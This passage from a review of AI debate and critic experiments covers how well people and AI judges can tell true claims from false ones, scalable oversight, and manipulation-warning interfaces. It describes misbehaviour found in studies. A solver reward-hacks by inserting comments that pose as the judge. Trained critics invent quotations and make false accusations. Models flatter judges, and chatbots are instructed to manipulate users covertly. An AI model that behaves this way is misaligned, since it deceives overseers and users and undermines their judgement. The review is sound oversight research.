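Michael and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation of their experiment that few people have opinions about an obscure science-fiction story. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) used COVID-19 as the topic in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*. From a survey of 650 Americans they recruited 34 people with mainstream views and 34 sceptics, who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks did not work.

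The judges assessed 121 claims, for example that homemade cloth masks block viral particles less well than surgical masks. GPT-4o played the debaters and the consultants. It could cite both reliable sources and misinformation, but the judges could not consult the sources. The judges gave an answer and a confidence rating, took part in three rounds in which they could ask questions, and then answered again. The researchers analysed 448 sessions with debaters and 448 with consultants.

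Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, with similar gains among mainstream judges (64.2% to 71.1%) and sceptics (62.0% to 69.0%). Consultancy left overall accuracy almost unchanged, at 61.4% before and 60.0% after, but lowered it among mainstream judges from 63.4% to 55.9% and raised it among sceptics from 59.3% to 64.3%. The difference between sceptics' final accuracy with debate and with consultancy could be due to chance.

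Consultancy did the most harm when the AI consultant opposed a mainstream judge's first answer. In these 116 sessions, accuracy fell from 65.5% to 52.6%. In 40 of them, the judge began with the wrong answer and the consultant argued for the right one, and 77.5% of these judges ended up right. In the other 76, the judge began with the right answer and the consultant argued for the wrong one, and only 39.5% of the judges kept their answer. Sceptics in the same position kept 60.9% of their correct answers.

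In Rahman and colleagues' data, judges across both groups switched to the consultant's side in about 60% of the sessions in which the consultant opposed them. This suggests that judges who faced disagreement more often came to agree with the consultant than resisted, although Rahman and colleagues write that disagreement frequently triggered resistance.

Adding an opponent helped judges keep correct answers much more than it helped them correct wrong ones. Mainstream judges went from right to wrong in 8.6% of debates and 22.9% of consultancies. The difference was largest for judges who were unsure at the start, among whom 41% of correct answers became wrong after consultancy, compared with 12% after debate. But debate was not reliably better than consultancy at correcting judges who began with a wrong answer.

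Some of the gap between debate and consultancy may come from how the researchers chose the judges. They ran the consultancies first, then invited 51 of the 68 judges back for the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. These judges were only slightly more accurate in their first answers, but careful people with practice may gain more from reading an argument. The evidence that wrong consultants misled judges is stronger, because it compares the same people's answers before and after the consultancy.

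The experiment is also a weaker test of the effect of prior beliefs than its design suggests, because sceptics and mainstream judges began with nearly the same accuracy. Their general views about the pandemic can therefore have had little effect on how often they were right about the specific claims.

In October 2026, Carro and colleagues published the largest recent experiments in which people judged AI debates. They chose ten scientific and technological topics that most people know little about, such as supersonic aircraft, quantum computers and mirror life (organisms built from mirror images of natural molecules). They wrote 100 pairs of statements on these topics, with one true and one false statement in each pair, but did not have experts verify them. One pair consisted of the claims that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s and that it funded research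 into them and gave up.

Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides in three turns of up to 100 words each. The debaters had no hidden text to quote from, and the researchers told the judges not to look anything up, so the judges had only the arguments and their own knowledge. Each of the 507 participants judged one case.

Ninety-two people each answered a question before and after reading a debate. The number who were right rose from 38 (41.3%) to 53 (57.6%), as 19 people switched to the right answer and four switched away from it. Among the 80 judges in consultancy, 16 switched to the right answer and 18 switched away from it, so accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%.

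The table shows how these results compare with the earlier ones.

| Experiment | Debaters | Verified quotations | Correct after consultancy | Correct after debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | Yes | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | Yes | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | Yes | 78% | 88% |
| Rahman and colleagues | GPT-4o | No | 60.0% (61.4% before) | 70.1% (63.2% before) |
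| Carro and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5 | No | 48.8% (51.3% before) | 57.6% (41.3% before) |

Judges did far better when they had quotations they could trust. The experiments also differed in other ways, including their questions and how much practice the judges had, so the table doesn't prove that the quotations caused the better results. But that explanation is consistent with what the judges said about how they decided.

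The 16-point gain in Carro and colleagues' debate group is probably an overestimate. The group happened to start well below the 50% expected from guessing and ended only a little above it. Its final accuracy was nine points higher than the consultancy group's, a difference that could easily be chance in groups of this size. Two further groups read the same kind of debates before discussing them and gained 11 and 4 points, but neither gain was statistically significant. Across all three groups, the accuracy of the 324 participants rose from about 48% to about 59%, so ten points is a better estimate of the gain from one short debate.

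Prior beliefs mattered more here than in the COVID-19 experiment. About half of the judges began with a false general belief about their topic, for instance that nobody had ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft. Debate raised these judges' accuracy on the specific claim from 20.0% to 44.4%, and the other judges' from 61.7% to 70.2%. The judges who began with a false belief improved more, though they had more room to improve. They were still wrong more often than right after debate and after every other procedure the researchers tried.

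A critic would be more useful if its effect spread beyond the claim it answered. To test whether this happens, Carro and colleagues had 89 participants read a debate about one claim and then answer a question about a different claim on the same topic. Before the debate, 50.6% were right about the first claim, and afterwards 58.4% were right about the second. The paper describes this as a benefit that transfers to related questions, but the result was not statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval for the 58.4% ran from 49% to 67%, so participants may have been doing no better than guessing.

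### Confidence after hearing one side or two

A persuader that works alone can make people more confident without making them more accurate. In Carro and colleagues' consultancies, average confidence rose from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale while accuracy fell slightly. In their debates, confidence rose less, from 58 to 68, and accuracy also rose.

Rahman and colleagues measured how well judges' confidence matched their accuracy with the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between a judge's stated probability of being right and the outcome (1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one). Lower scores are better, and always saying 50% scores 0.25. Debate improved the score from 0.272 to 0.231. Consultancy, in which judges heard one adviser, worsened it from 0.266 to 0.335, so those judges would have scored better by always saying 50%.

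How far a judge's confidence can be trusted after a debate depends on the evidence the judge can check. Khan and colleagues found that 94% of debate verdicts were correct when the judge was at least 75% confident. With a similar cut-off, Carro and colleagues found that 74% were correct among judges who had no verified quotations. The two teams used slightly different scales, but the gap is large. Someone who feels sure after reading two fluent AI arguments they can't check may be wrong about a quarter of the time.

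### Panels and AI judges

Combining several people's verdicts raised accuracy further. Khan and colleagues pooled the answers of up to six judges per question, giving more weight to the confident ones, and accuracy after debate rose from 88% to between 95% and 98%. Carro and colleagues sorted people who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three. A simple majority vote was right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% after it. Weighting each vote by the judge's confidence raised these figures to 45.8% and 65.3%, the latter being the highest final accuracy in their human experiments. The weighting added little, since the difference between 62.5% and 65.3% is two groups out of 72.

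These groups never met; the researchers assembled them afterwards from existing answers, so the result shows what counting independent votes can do. Counting votes magnifies the judges' existing tendency to be right or wrong. If three independent judges are each right 60% of the time, their majority is right about 65% of the time, but if each is right 40% of the time, the majority is right about 35% of the time. A vote is therefore most useful after something else, such as a debate, has made the individual judges better than chance.

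As the theory predicts, voting did not correct shared misconceptions. In half of the 72 groups, most members began with a false general belief about the topic. After the debate and the weighted vote, these groups were right 44.4% of the time, compared with 86.1% for the others.

Discussion did not clearly improve accuracy either. Carro and colleagues had 127 people read a debate and then discuss it in small groups in online chat rooms for three to ten minutes. Their accuracy was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it, while their average confidence rose from 66 to 71. In another experiment, 105 people each discussed the debate with two AI models, and accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, a change too small to distinguish from chance. If a platform wants a crowd to judge a critic's objections, these results favour collecting separate verdicts over hosting a discussion.

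Readers might instead leave the judging to an AI assistant. Carro and colleagues tested AI judges weaker than the debater, and most gained little from the debates or lost accuracy. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that may be due to chance, and that of Gemma-3-4B, a small, freely downloadable model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks. Most of these models probably knew the facts from their training, so debate was more likely to mislead them than to inform them. Khan and colleagues' AI judges could not have worked out the answers without the story, which was hidden from them. Their accuracy was 48% unaided, 54% after consultancy and 76% after debate.

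Rahman and colleagues obtained a more favourable result by telling GPT-4o to judge as if it had the age, politics and COVID-19 beliefs of one of their participants. With these instructions, GPT-4o was right in up to 78.5% of debates, compared with 70.1% for the participants and 69.8% for GPT-4o without them. The experiment doesn't show why an assumed identity helped. Carro and colleagues also gave models beliefs to hold, but those models were about as accurate as people.

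### How a critic in everyday use would differ

The judges in these experiments were much more attentive than most readers. They were paid, and the researchers removed many of the careless ones. Khan and colleagues trained 30 judges and kept 21. Carro and colleagues used 507 responses from about 690 recruits, after dropping people who failed an attention check, among others. Rahman and colleagues' judges spent about 11 minutes on each claim, while someone scrolling through social media might spend a few seconds. Even so, inattention contributed to 25% of the mistaken debate verdicts in Khan and colleagues' experiment and 38% in Michael and colleagues'.

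Timing would also differ, because both sides in the experiments argued before the judge gave a verdict, whereas a critic on a social platform may reply hours after a post has spread, when most readers have moved on. Michael and colleagues' debates suggest that people may judge wrongly if they don't wait for a reply. Their judges could stop whenever they liked, and in a quarter of the mistaken verdicts they had stopped after one round, before either debater could answer the other's lies. Sometimes there will be no critic at all, and the consultancy results may then be too optimistic, because Michael and colleagues' judges worried that their consultant might be lying, whereas someone chatting with a helpful assistant may not think to worry.

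The debaters were also evenly matched. In the experiments with AI debaters, the same model argued both sides under the same word limit. Outside these experiments, a persuader may be a more capable model than the reader's critic, and it will have no limit of 100 words a turn. Short, equal turns remove the advantage of piling up claims, as similar limits did in the Oxford persuasion experiments, so they also remove much of what a critic would have to deal with. Experiments that vary the critic's strength are needed to find out how much weaker than the persuader it can be and still help.

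Finally, the researchers had no stake in the answers and assigned a debater to each side of every question, so judges never read a claim that someone had chosen to leave unanswered. None of these experiments tested whether judges would notice a critic that answered only one side.

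## Experiments on how strong the critic must be

Researchers mostly use AI models in every role, including the judge's, so that they can vary the critic's strength by swapping models and run thousands of debates. Three gaps in capability matter in these experiments. If the persuader is more capable than the critic, the critic will miss flaws or explain them badly. If the critic is more capable than the reader, it can notice things that the reader would not, but the reader will find its criticisms harder to check. The gap between persuader and reader determines how much help the reader needs.

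These gaps can vary independently because a model can be good at solving problems but bad at spotting errors, or good at spotting errors but bad at convincing anyone of them. These mismatches explain several of the results. If capability were a single number, any two of the gaps would determine the third. For example, a persuader 300 points above the reader would be 200 points above a critic that was 100 points above the reader.

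### The gap between the debaters and the judge

Researchers often measure such gaps with *Elo ratings*, which come from chess. The difference between two players' ratings predicts how often the weaker player will win:

P(weaker player wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^(gap / 400))

With a gap of 400 points, the weaker player's chance is 1 / (1 + 10), or about 9%. With a gap of 200 points it is about 24%, and with no gap it is 50%.

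*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) applied these ratings to debate. One model argued both sides of a question over three rounds while another model judged. The judge won if it chose the right answer; otherwise the debater won. Thirteen models played both roles, so each earned one rating as a judge and another as a debater. The researchers then compared both ratings with each model's general rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers.

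On three of the four question sets, models with higher general ratings were better judges, but their debater ratings were about the same as those of weaker models. This is expected when the same model argues both sides, because any improvement in one debater also improves its opponent. On the fourth set, general ability made little difference in either role.

From these results, Engels and colleagues estimated how often a judge would succeed against debaters with a higher general rating. The estimated success rate fell towards 50%, the score for guessing, as the gap grew. At a gap of 400 points it was 51.7%, even with the best use of intermediate judges. In that scheme, a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. The 51.7% isn't comparable with the 9% in the chess formula, because the 400 points here measure general ability rather than skill at debate,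 and because a judge can win half the time by guessing.

The estimate is also an extrapolation. The strongest and weakest models in the study were only 274 points apart, and each set had just 20 questions. The estimate is a reason to doubt that a judge can rely on debate between much more capable systems. But the two debaters were always equally strong, so it doesn't show how well a critic would do against a stronger opponent.

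Other experiments suggest that the size of the gap between debaters and judge, on its own, poorly predicts whether debate helps the judge. Carro and colleagues considered the gap in their 2026 experiments largest for people and small open models, but debate helped people and made Gemma-3-4B less accurate.

### When a critic improves a weaker judge's verdicts

In 2024, Kenton and colleagues tested weak AI judges on mathematics, coding and logic problems that the judges could see in full. Debate helped these judges less than it had helped judges assessing stories they could not read, so it was unclear whether an opponent helps a judge that already has all the information it needs.

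In a 2026 experiment by Elasky and colleagues, a model called the proposer solved a problem and argued for its solution. Another copy of the same model, the critic, decided whether it agreed and explained why. After two rounds of speeches, a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. In the comparison condition, the proposer argued without a critic.

Most earlier experiments forced one debater to defend a wrong answer. In this experiment, the proposer defended its own solution and the critic was free to endorse it, which is closer to how an honest critic would work. The experiment used 976 programming-contest questions and 120 logic puzzles in which the solver must infer a rule from coloured grids. The proposer and critic were the same model, so neither had an advantage over the other, and the experiment measured the gap between critic and judge.

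Elasky and colleagues scored the judges with *macro-F1*, which averages how well a judge identifies correct solutions and how well it identifies incorrect ones. If half the solutions were correct, a judge that approved everything would be right half the time but would score only 33 out of 100.

| Task | Proposer and critic | Judge | Problems solved alone (debater, judge) | Change in judge's score with a critic | Correct verdicts in which the judge did its own checking (without critic, with critic) |
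|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 74%, 65% | +14.0 | 99%, 98% |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 63%, 13% | +14.0 | 88%, 91% |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 61%, 29% | +15.7 | 100%, 100% |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 68%, 59% | +1.4 | 82%, 31% |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65%, 52% | −0.2 | 67%, 53% |

The critic helped in three of the five pairings, with gains of about 7 to 16 points, and made no detectable difference in the other two. The low end of that range comes from the first pairing, where the gain fell to 7.3 points when the researchers gave the judge simpler instructions.

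The gap in problem-solving ability does not explain which judges benefited from a critic. The larger Qwen and gpt-oss models each solved about nine percentage points more of the coding problems than their judges did, but only the Qwen judge benefited.

In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones. In the gpt-oss pairing it was slightly worse, and in the last pairing it was less than one point better. All the models were better at checking solutions than at producing them, so that alone was not enough to make a critic useful. The critic also had to be better at checking than the judge it was helping.

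In the successful pairings, the judges nearly always worked through the problem themselves, with or without a critic. In the other two, they did so less often when they had a critique, and tended to summarise the critique instead. If people react the same way, adding a critic could make some of them check less than they would alone.

Elasky and colleagues' two conditions are that the critic classifies answers better than the judge and that the judge verifies what the critic says. The evidence for the first is stronger. In the successful pairings, judges with a critic scored within three points of the critic's own score, as they would have if they had simply copied its opinion. Copying would not have helped them in the other two pairings, where the critic had no real advantage. In every pairing, the conditions were either both met or both unmet, so the experiment can't show whether verification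 is necessary in its own right. To separate them, researchers would need a judge that defers to a much better critic.

The choice of score may also have made the critic look more helpful than it was. A commenter on *When does debate help a weak judge*, an online post about the research, pointed out that F1 gives higher scores to judges whose verdicts are evenly divided, and that judges who hear only a proposer tend to approve too much. When half the solutions are correct, a judge that guesses at random gets a macro-F1 of 50 if it approves half of them, but about 40 if it approves 90%.

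Even so, in the three successful pairings, the share of incorrect solutions that judges approved fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while the share of correct solutions that they rejected stayed about the same. If half the solutions were correct, that would raise plain accuracy by roughly four or five points, which is less than the headline scores suggest.

Most of the benefit came from the critic's first statement. When the researchers removed all later speeches, judges in the successful pairings gave the same verdict in 94% to 99% of cases. This is encouraging for a defence against persuasion, because one critique is far cheaper to produce than a debate and takes less of a reader's attention. However, the critics in this experiment rarely invented objections, so there were few false accusations for a rebuttal to correct.

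Elasky and colleagues warn that five pairings can support a hypothesis but can't establish a law. The successful pairings were also the most capable ones, so other differences between the models may have contributed. In *When does debate help a weak judge*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal describe the condition as a minimum level of capability in the judge, but they also report that the judge's raw capability does not predict the result. In coding and logic, a judge can often test an objection directly, for instance by working through a counterexample, but it can't do that with a claim about whether closing a swimming pool is fair to older residents.

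Still, the condition suggests that anyone planning to offer a critic to the public could first give it and a group of people the same set of claims with known answers, and see which does better. If the critic is no better than its readers at spotting false claims, it can do little to help them, however well it writes.

### When the persuader is stronger than the critic

Members of the public are more likely to face a persuader that is stronger than their critic. Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* comes close to testing this, because the researchers strengthened each side separately. They used *best-of-N* selection, in which a model writes N answers and the researchers keep the one a judge rates highest. A larger N selects more strongly for answers that please the judge.

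Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions to each problem and 50 critiques of each solution, and a weaker open model judged them. On programming problems, when the judge saw no critique, selecting the solutions it rated highest led to more favourable judgements but less accurate solutions. Adding a single ordinary critique largely removed this effect. Using the best of ten critiques instead of an ordinary one made no clear difference to accuracy, even when the researchers also selected the best solution from many.

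This suggests that a critic can help without matching the persuader's effort. But both sides used the same underlying model, so the critic's only disadvantage was having fewer attempts. The main experiments also covered only 28 questions, and the estimates became noisier as the selection grew stricter. Arcadia Alignment therefore leave open whether a stronger critic would help, particularly on harder questions.

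To save money, the researchers did not let their critics reason privately before replying. The critics often announced several supposed flaws and withdrew them before reaching a real one, and by then the judge was very suspicious of the critics. A critique assistant that raises every objection it can think of may lose the reader's attention before it gets to the correct one.

Preliminary training runs at Google DeepMind for *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* point the other way. Researchers trained a model to win over a judge while a critic that did not learn opposed it. This worked no better than training with no critic, and in some runs it worked worse. The critic helped only when it trained alongside its opponent. Selecting the best of 20 answers is much milder pressure than a long training run, so a fixed critic may cope with a persuader that picks its best reply but fail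 against one that has had time to learn what the critic misses. Neither experiment was large enough to settle this.

Elasky and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Saunders and colleagues, which found that larger models write answers that are harder to critique but are also better critics. These effects may offset each other when persuader and critic both improve. But if a campaign uses this year's model and its readers have last year's critic, the campaign's arguments may be harder to critique while the critic is no better at critiquing them.

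Some experiments have set unequal models against each other. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) had four models debate 145 questions without agreed answers, most of them moral dilemmas, before a weaker AI judge. OpenAI's o3 won more than 70% of the time on a measure that controlled for which side each model argued. Its greater skill gave it an advantage even though its opponent could reply to everything it said. But in debates where both models wrote at the same time, the judge chose the same side of a question about 85% of the time, whichever model argued for it. The stronger model probably gained most on questions where the judge didn't strongly favour one side.

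The experiment could not show whether the stronger model led judges away from the truth, because the questions had no right answers. When the models spoke in turn, the judge favoured the second speaker in five of the six match-ups. A critic that replies to a finished message also speaks second, which may partly make up for being the weaker model, but this would help the critic whether or not its objection is correct.

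Carro and colleagues also tested how well a model argues against its own beliefs, meaning the answers it gives consistently when asked the same question in different words. This matters because a critic that must rebut every message will often have to do so. All four models won more often when they argued for their own beliefs. But when GPT-5 compared pairs of arguments by the same model, it rated those against the model's beliefs as clearer and more relevant.

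One possible explanation is that the models and the judge started with similar beliefs because their training text is similar. An argument against a model's beliefs would then also contradict the judge's, and might lose despite being well written. If so, we can infer little from the result about whether insincere arguments are easier to detect, but it does suggest that people should not choose a critic by how polished its rebuttals look.

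When Carro and colleagues let the models choose a side and described a judge who disagreed with them, the models often switched to the judge's side. A critic that is free to agree or disagree, like the one in Elasky and colleagues' experiment, could therefore flatter the reader if it knows the reader's views.

### What critics learn when a judge rewards them

A developer could try to build a better critic by rewarding it whenever it convinces a judge. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, an early test of this approach, used the same kind of hidden stories as Michael and colleagues. Training the debaters to win made the judge more accurate. In later experiments, the judge could see the whole problem, and the critics' behaviour was less reassuring.

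The Google DeepMind experiment is the most detailed of these. One version of the Gemini model played both a solver, which answered competition-style mathematics problems, and a critic, which argued that the answer was wrong. A weaker Gemini model judged whether the answer was correct. Training rewarded the solver more when the judge approved the answer and the critic more when the judge did not. The judge stayed the same throughout and was not given the correct answers, which were not used anywhere in training.

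Without a critic, the solver soon learned to exploit the judge, a failure called *reward hacking*. It added comments to its solutions that were written as if by the judge or the critic. By 30% through training, about 90% of its solutions contained such comments. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. The solver's accuracy fell even as its rewards rose.

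With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. The solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% for a model trained directly on correct answers. More importantly, accuracy did not collapse after its peak. Developers who don't know the right answers can't tell when to stop training, so they need a method that stays safe if they train for too long.

This worked only when the critic had a word limit of between 50 and 150 words. In preliminary runs without a limit, it wrote longer and longer critiques, and the judge sided with it on almost every problem. The DeepMind researchers think a critic trained this way will exploit the judge unless the rules prevent it. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* describes a similar problem in work by Wells and colleagues, where the solver became more accurate but the critic learned to sway the judge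 with spurious objections.

Instructions to be honest did not prevent this. The DeepMind critic's default instructions told it to confirm correct solutions and to raise only errors that changed the answer. Early in training it often conceded that a solution was right, but by the end it rarely did, and it had learned to quibble about ambiguous wording in the problem. It behaved the same way when the researchers instructed it to attack instead.

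The critic's arguments became more misleading when the judge was weaker. The researchers limited one judge to fewer than 50 words and stopped it from reasoning beforehand. This judge was easily swayed, and the critic made up quotations from the solution, falsely accused the solver of misreading the problem, and put its claims in bold type and capital letters. A large gap in ability between critic and reader can thus make bluffing more effective than finding real errors.

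In a separate test, the critic learned to classify solutions well when the researchers rewarded it for correct classifications, but it improved only slowly when they rewarded it for bringing the judge to the correct verdict. The judge may have changed its verdicts too rarely or too inconsistently for the critic to learn from them. Being able to identify the right answer did not make the critic good at convincing a weaker judge of it, so a critic's expertise is not a measure of how much it will help.

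When the researchers trained the solver on a smaller set of problems, its skill at pleasing the judge carried over to new problems better than its mathematical skill did. They suggest this is because a judge makes the same kinds of mistake on many questions, while each mathematics problem needs its own solution. A persuader trained on the reactions of millions of people could likewise learn a few tricks that work on almost any subject.

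The mathematical analysis in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (November 2026) indicates that even small amounts of error in the judge's feedback can disproportionately damage what the debaters learn. It also shows that having the debaters compete is sometimes worse than having them cooperate.

The DeepMind results suggest that training a company's public critic on the most obvious feedback, readers' votes on whether a rebuttal was convincing, would reward bluffing, especially on subjects that readers know little about. Training the critic to classify claims whose truth is already known looks safer, although it would not teach it to explain its answers.

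### Unequal length, computing power, evidence and speed

The DeepMind experiment limited the length of the critic's responses but not of the solver's original solution, so a critic limited to 150 words could protect the judge from a much longer argument. This fits the finding that a single critique gives most of the benefit, and it suggests that a critic does not have to answer every claim a persuader makes. However, the researchers acknowledge that 150 words may be too few to explain a subtle error.

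A critic uses extra computing power, so an experiment that adds one should check whether that power would be better used elsewhere. Elasky and colleagues gave the judge two independent advocates instead of one, but this helped less than a critic did on the coding problems. Arcadia Alignment let the proposer's reasoning run as long as the longest debate. The debates still produced more accurate answers on programming problems and logic puzzles, but the extra thinking worked better on formal mathematical proofs. Where extra computing power mostly makes the persuader more convincing, as in political argument, it is probably better used on a critic.

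Such effort is a heavier burden for a personal critic than for a campaign. A campaign can put a lot of effort into choosing the best version of one message and then send it to a million people, while a personal critic has to answer whatever arrives, for one reader at a time. A shared critique that everyone sees would spread the effort across many readers, as the campaign does.

In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) had AIs debate 100 school-level mathematics problems and gave some debaters a calculator that the judge did not have. They measured how much more the judge believed an AI when it argued for the right answer than when it argued for the wrong one. They argue that the judge's accuracy can be misleading, because a judge who believes everything a mostly truthful AI says will usually be right but has no protection when the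 AI lies.

On this measure debate did best, and the truth had a larger advantage when the debaters were more capable. The judge did worst when it could question a single adviser, worse than with no help at all. Reading one argument from the adviser, without a conversation, did less harm. The experiment was small and used only one judge, GPT-4o-mini, but it adds to the evidence that conversation with an unopposed persuader is particularly risky.

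Both debaters had the calculator, and the judge didn't. In Elasky and colleagues' experiment, too, the proposer and critic worked from the same problem. Outside the laboratory, a persuader may have evidence that the critic can't obtain. If a council's chatbot quotes an unpublished survey of pool users, a more capable critic can't check the figure any better than a weak one can. It can only point out that nobody outside the council has seen the survey.

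The critic's speed made no difference in these experiments either, because the judge always waited for its reply. If a reader will not wait, a small critic that immediately gives one correct objection could be more useful than a large one that takes a minute to write a better critique. The small critic would still have to be better than the reader at telling true claims from false ones.

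## Experiments with warnings and annotations during a conversation

A critic can also intervene during the conversation, before the reader has settled on an opinion. Several teams tested this in 2026. Most of their critics labelled the persuader's tactics, revealed its aim or warned the reader about chatbots in general, rather than answering the persuader's claims. All of these take less time to read than a rebuttal.

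These experiments mainly measured resistance, meaning how much less the persuader moved people who saw the warning. Resistance is an improvement only when the persuader is wrong. To measure discernment, researchers would also have to show the warning to people talking to an honest adviser that argues for accurate conclusions, and test whether they still learn from the adviser.

### Labelling manipulation turn by turn

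Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, report the largest reduction. Each of their 488 American participants chose an everyday question they felt unsure about, such as whether to trust companies with their data, and discussed it with a chatbot for seven to ten messages. The researchers had told the chatbot to steer people towards a harmful belief without revealing that it had an aim. For example, it might nudge someone who asked about managing money towards high-risk decisions.

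About half of the participants used an ordinary chat window. The others used DISARM, an interface that points out manipulation as it happens. After the chatbot's third reply, DISARM displayed a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative and named the kind of pressure in the latest reply. A small tag under each manipulative reply, including earlier ones, showed whether the pressure was emotional, cognitive or social. Participants who clicked on a reply saw the relevant phrase highlighted, the name of the tactic (flattery, for instance) and the hidden incentive it might serve. An earlier version had a permanent side panel listing everything detected so far, but the 12 people who tried it found it overwhelming and rarely used it.

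Participants rated how true a statement about their topic was, from 0 to 100, before and after the conversation. Their ratings moved 15.3 points towards the view the chatbot was promoting without DISARM, and 3.3 points with it, a 78% reduction. Participants' confidence in their answers rose by about 11 points in both groups.

Before each reply, the chatbot wrote a plan that named the tactic and incentive it would use. DISARM took its labels from this plan, so a real defender could not have produced them. Smith and colleagues chose this design to test the labels separately from the accuracy of any detector. They also tried a detector that read only the conversation, and it failed. Two of the researchers labelled 100 replies by hand and agreed with each other only moderately. A language model's labels barely agreed with theirs, scoring between 0.01 and 0.11 on a scale where 0 is the agreement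 expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

The 78% may therefore reflect what a defender could achieve with inside knowledge of the manipulator's plan. But Smith and colleagues tested the notice, tags, explanations and a running summary as a package, so most of the protection might have come from the general statement that the chatbot could be manipulative, rather than from the labels. Any defender could make that statement without knowing the chatbot's plan. For the same reason, a defender could just as easily place it beside an honest adviser and make people resist good advice.

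The experiment cannot show whether that would happen, because every participant talked to the manipulative chatbot. Smith and colleagues adapted their chatbot from *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), a study that did include conversations without manipulation. Adding the general statement to conversations like those would directly test discernment.

The transcripts give some idea of how people resisted. Smith and colleagues classified all 1,927 messages that DISARM users sent. Users simply carried on with the conversation in 40.5% of them, disputed what the chatbot had told them in 28.4%, often by questioning its reasoning, and challenged its motives in 4.6%. Only 1.1% asked for sources or proof. The count includes messages sent before the notice appeared, so it probably understates how much people pushed back once warned. Users rarely asked for evidence, so much of the resistance probably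 came from discounting the advice rather than checking it.

### Warnings from a critic that sees only the text

*AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) tested a critic that had no access to the persuader's plan. An animated dog sat beside the chat window while a separate, freely downloadable model read each exchange. When the model detected manipulation, the dog barked, named the suspected type and asked the user a question about the exchange. The model looked for five types of manipulation: flattery, favouring a brand, claiming human feelings or memories, slipping in a topic the user had not raised, and encouraging something harmful.

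The 150 participants, 30 in each of five conditions, used a chatbot to plan a trip to Paris and then to research a work presentation. In 10 of its 28 turns, the chatbot followed instructions to manipulate them, and after each of these they chose whether to follow its recommendation.

| What participants received | Manipulative recommendations they followed |
|---|---|
| No warning | 71.7% |
| A briefing beforehand | 60.0% |
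| A briefing, plus writing an example of manipulation | 59.3% |
| Immediate warnings that they could dismiss | 53.7% |
| Immediate warnings that required a written reply | 63.0% |

Only the dismissible warnings produced a statistically significant reduction. Poonsiriwong and colleagues had expected that requiring a reply would help by making people stop and think. The difference between the two kinds of immediate warning could be due to chance, so there is no good evidence that requiring a reply made the warnings less effective.

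The clearest evidence of benefit comes from a choice between two real Paris hotels, both with online listings that participants could look up. The chatbot praised the hotel that cost more and had worse ratings. Half of the participants without warnings chose it, compared with 13% of those with dismissible warnings.

Some of the other recommendations were not obviously bad. In the flattery turns, for instance, the chatbot complimented the user and then made a suggestion. A user who rejected the suggestion because the dog barked counts as having resisted manipulation, but may have missed a useful idea. The researchers also counted unanswered choices as resistance, and participants left 18% of the end-of-task choices unanswered.

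Participants could flag suspicious messages themselves, but 80% of them never flagged a manipulative one. The warnings also didn't make people more likely to report afterwards that manipulation had taken place. Poonsiriwong and colleagues conclude that recognising manipulation and resisting it may be separate outcomes. But at least in the groups with immediate warnings, people may have flagged few messages partly because they had little reason to flag one that had already triggered a warning. The experiment doesn't show whether people looked up the hotels or just trusted the warnings.

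The detector's labels matched the script on about 80% of turns. In the group with dismissible warnings, it flagged an average of 8.7 of the 10 manipulative turns and 4.1 of the 18 ordinary ones, so about a third of the warnings were false. At the same detection and false-alarm rates, about 70% of warnings would be false if only one turn in ten were manipulative.

Even these rates may be hard to match in everyday use. The researchers told the detector which five tactics to look for, and its definitions closely matched the instructions they had given the chatbot. For example, they told the chatbot to claim a memory from its own life and the detector to look for claims of lived experience. DISARM's chatbot could use 17 tactics and tried to be subtle, which may be why the detector in that study did so much worse.

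Participants in AI Watchdog also made choices after ordinary turns, but the reported compliance rates cover only manipulative turns. Comparing compliance after both kinds of turn would show whether the watchdog helped people reject bad recommendations in particular or made them wary of all recommendations.

### Disclosing what the chatbot is trying to do

A detector is unnecessary if the organisation that runs the chatbot reveals the chatbot's purpose. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested such a disclosure with 1,500 adults in the UK. A chatbot argued for one of 60 policies, using the evidence-based instructions that had worked best for Hackenburg and colleagues in 2025. One group saw no label. Another saw a card and a banner stating that the chatbot was an AI, in line with an EU rule that took effect in August 2026. A third group also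 learned which position the chatbot would argue for, how it would argue, and that it had instructions to change their opinion. This group's card quoted those instructions, including the order to conceal the chatbot's goal.

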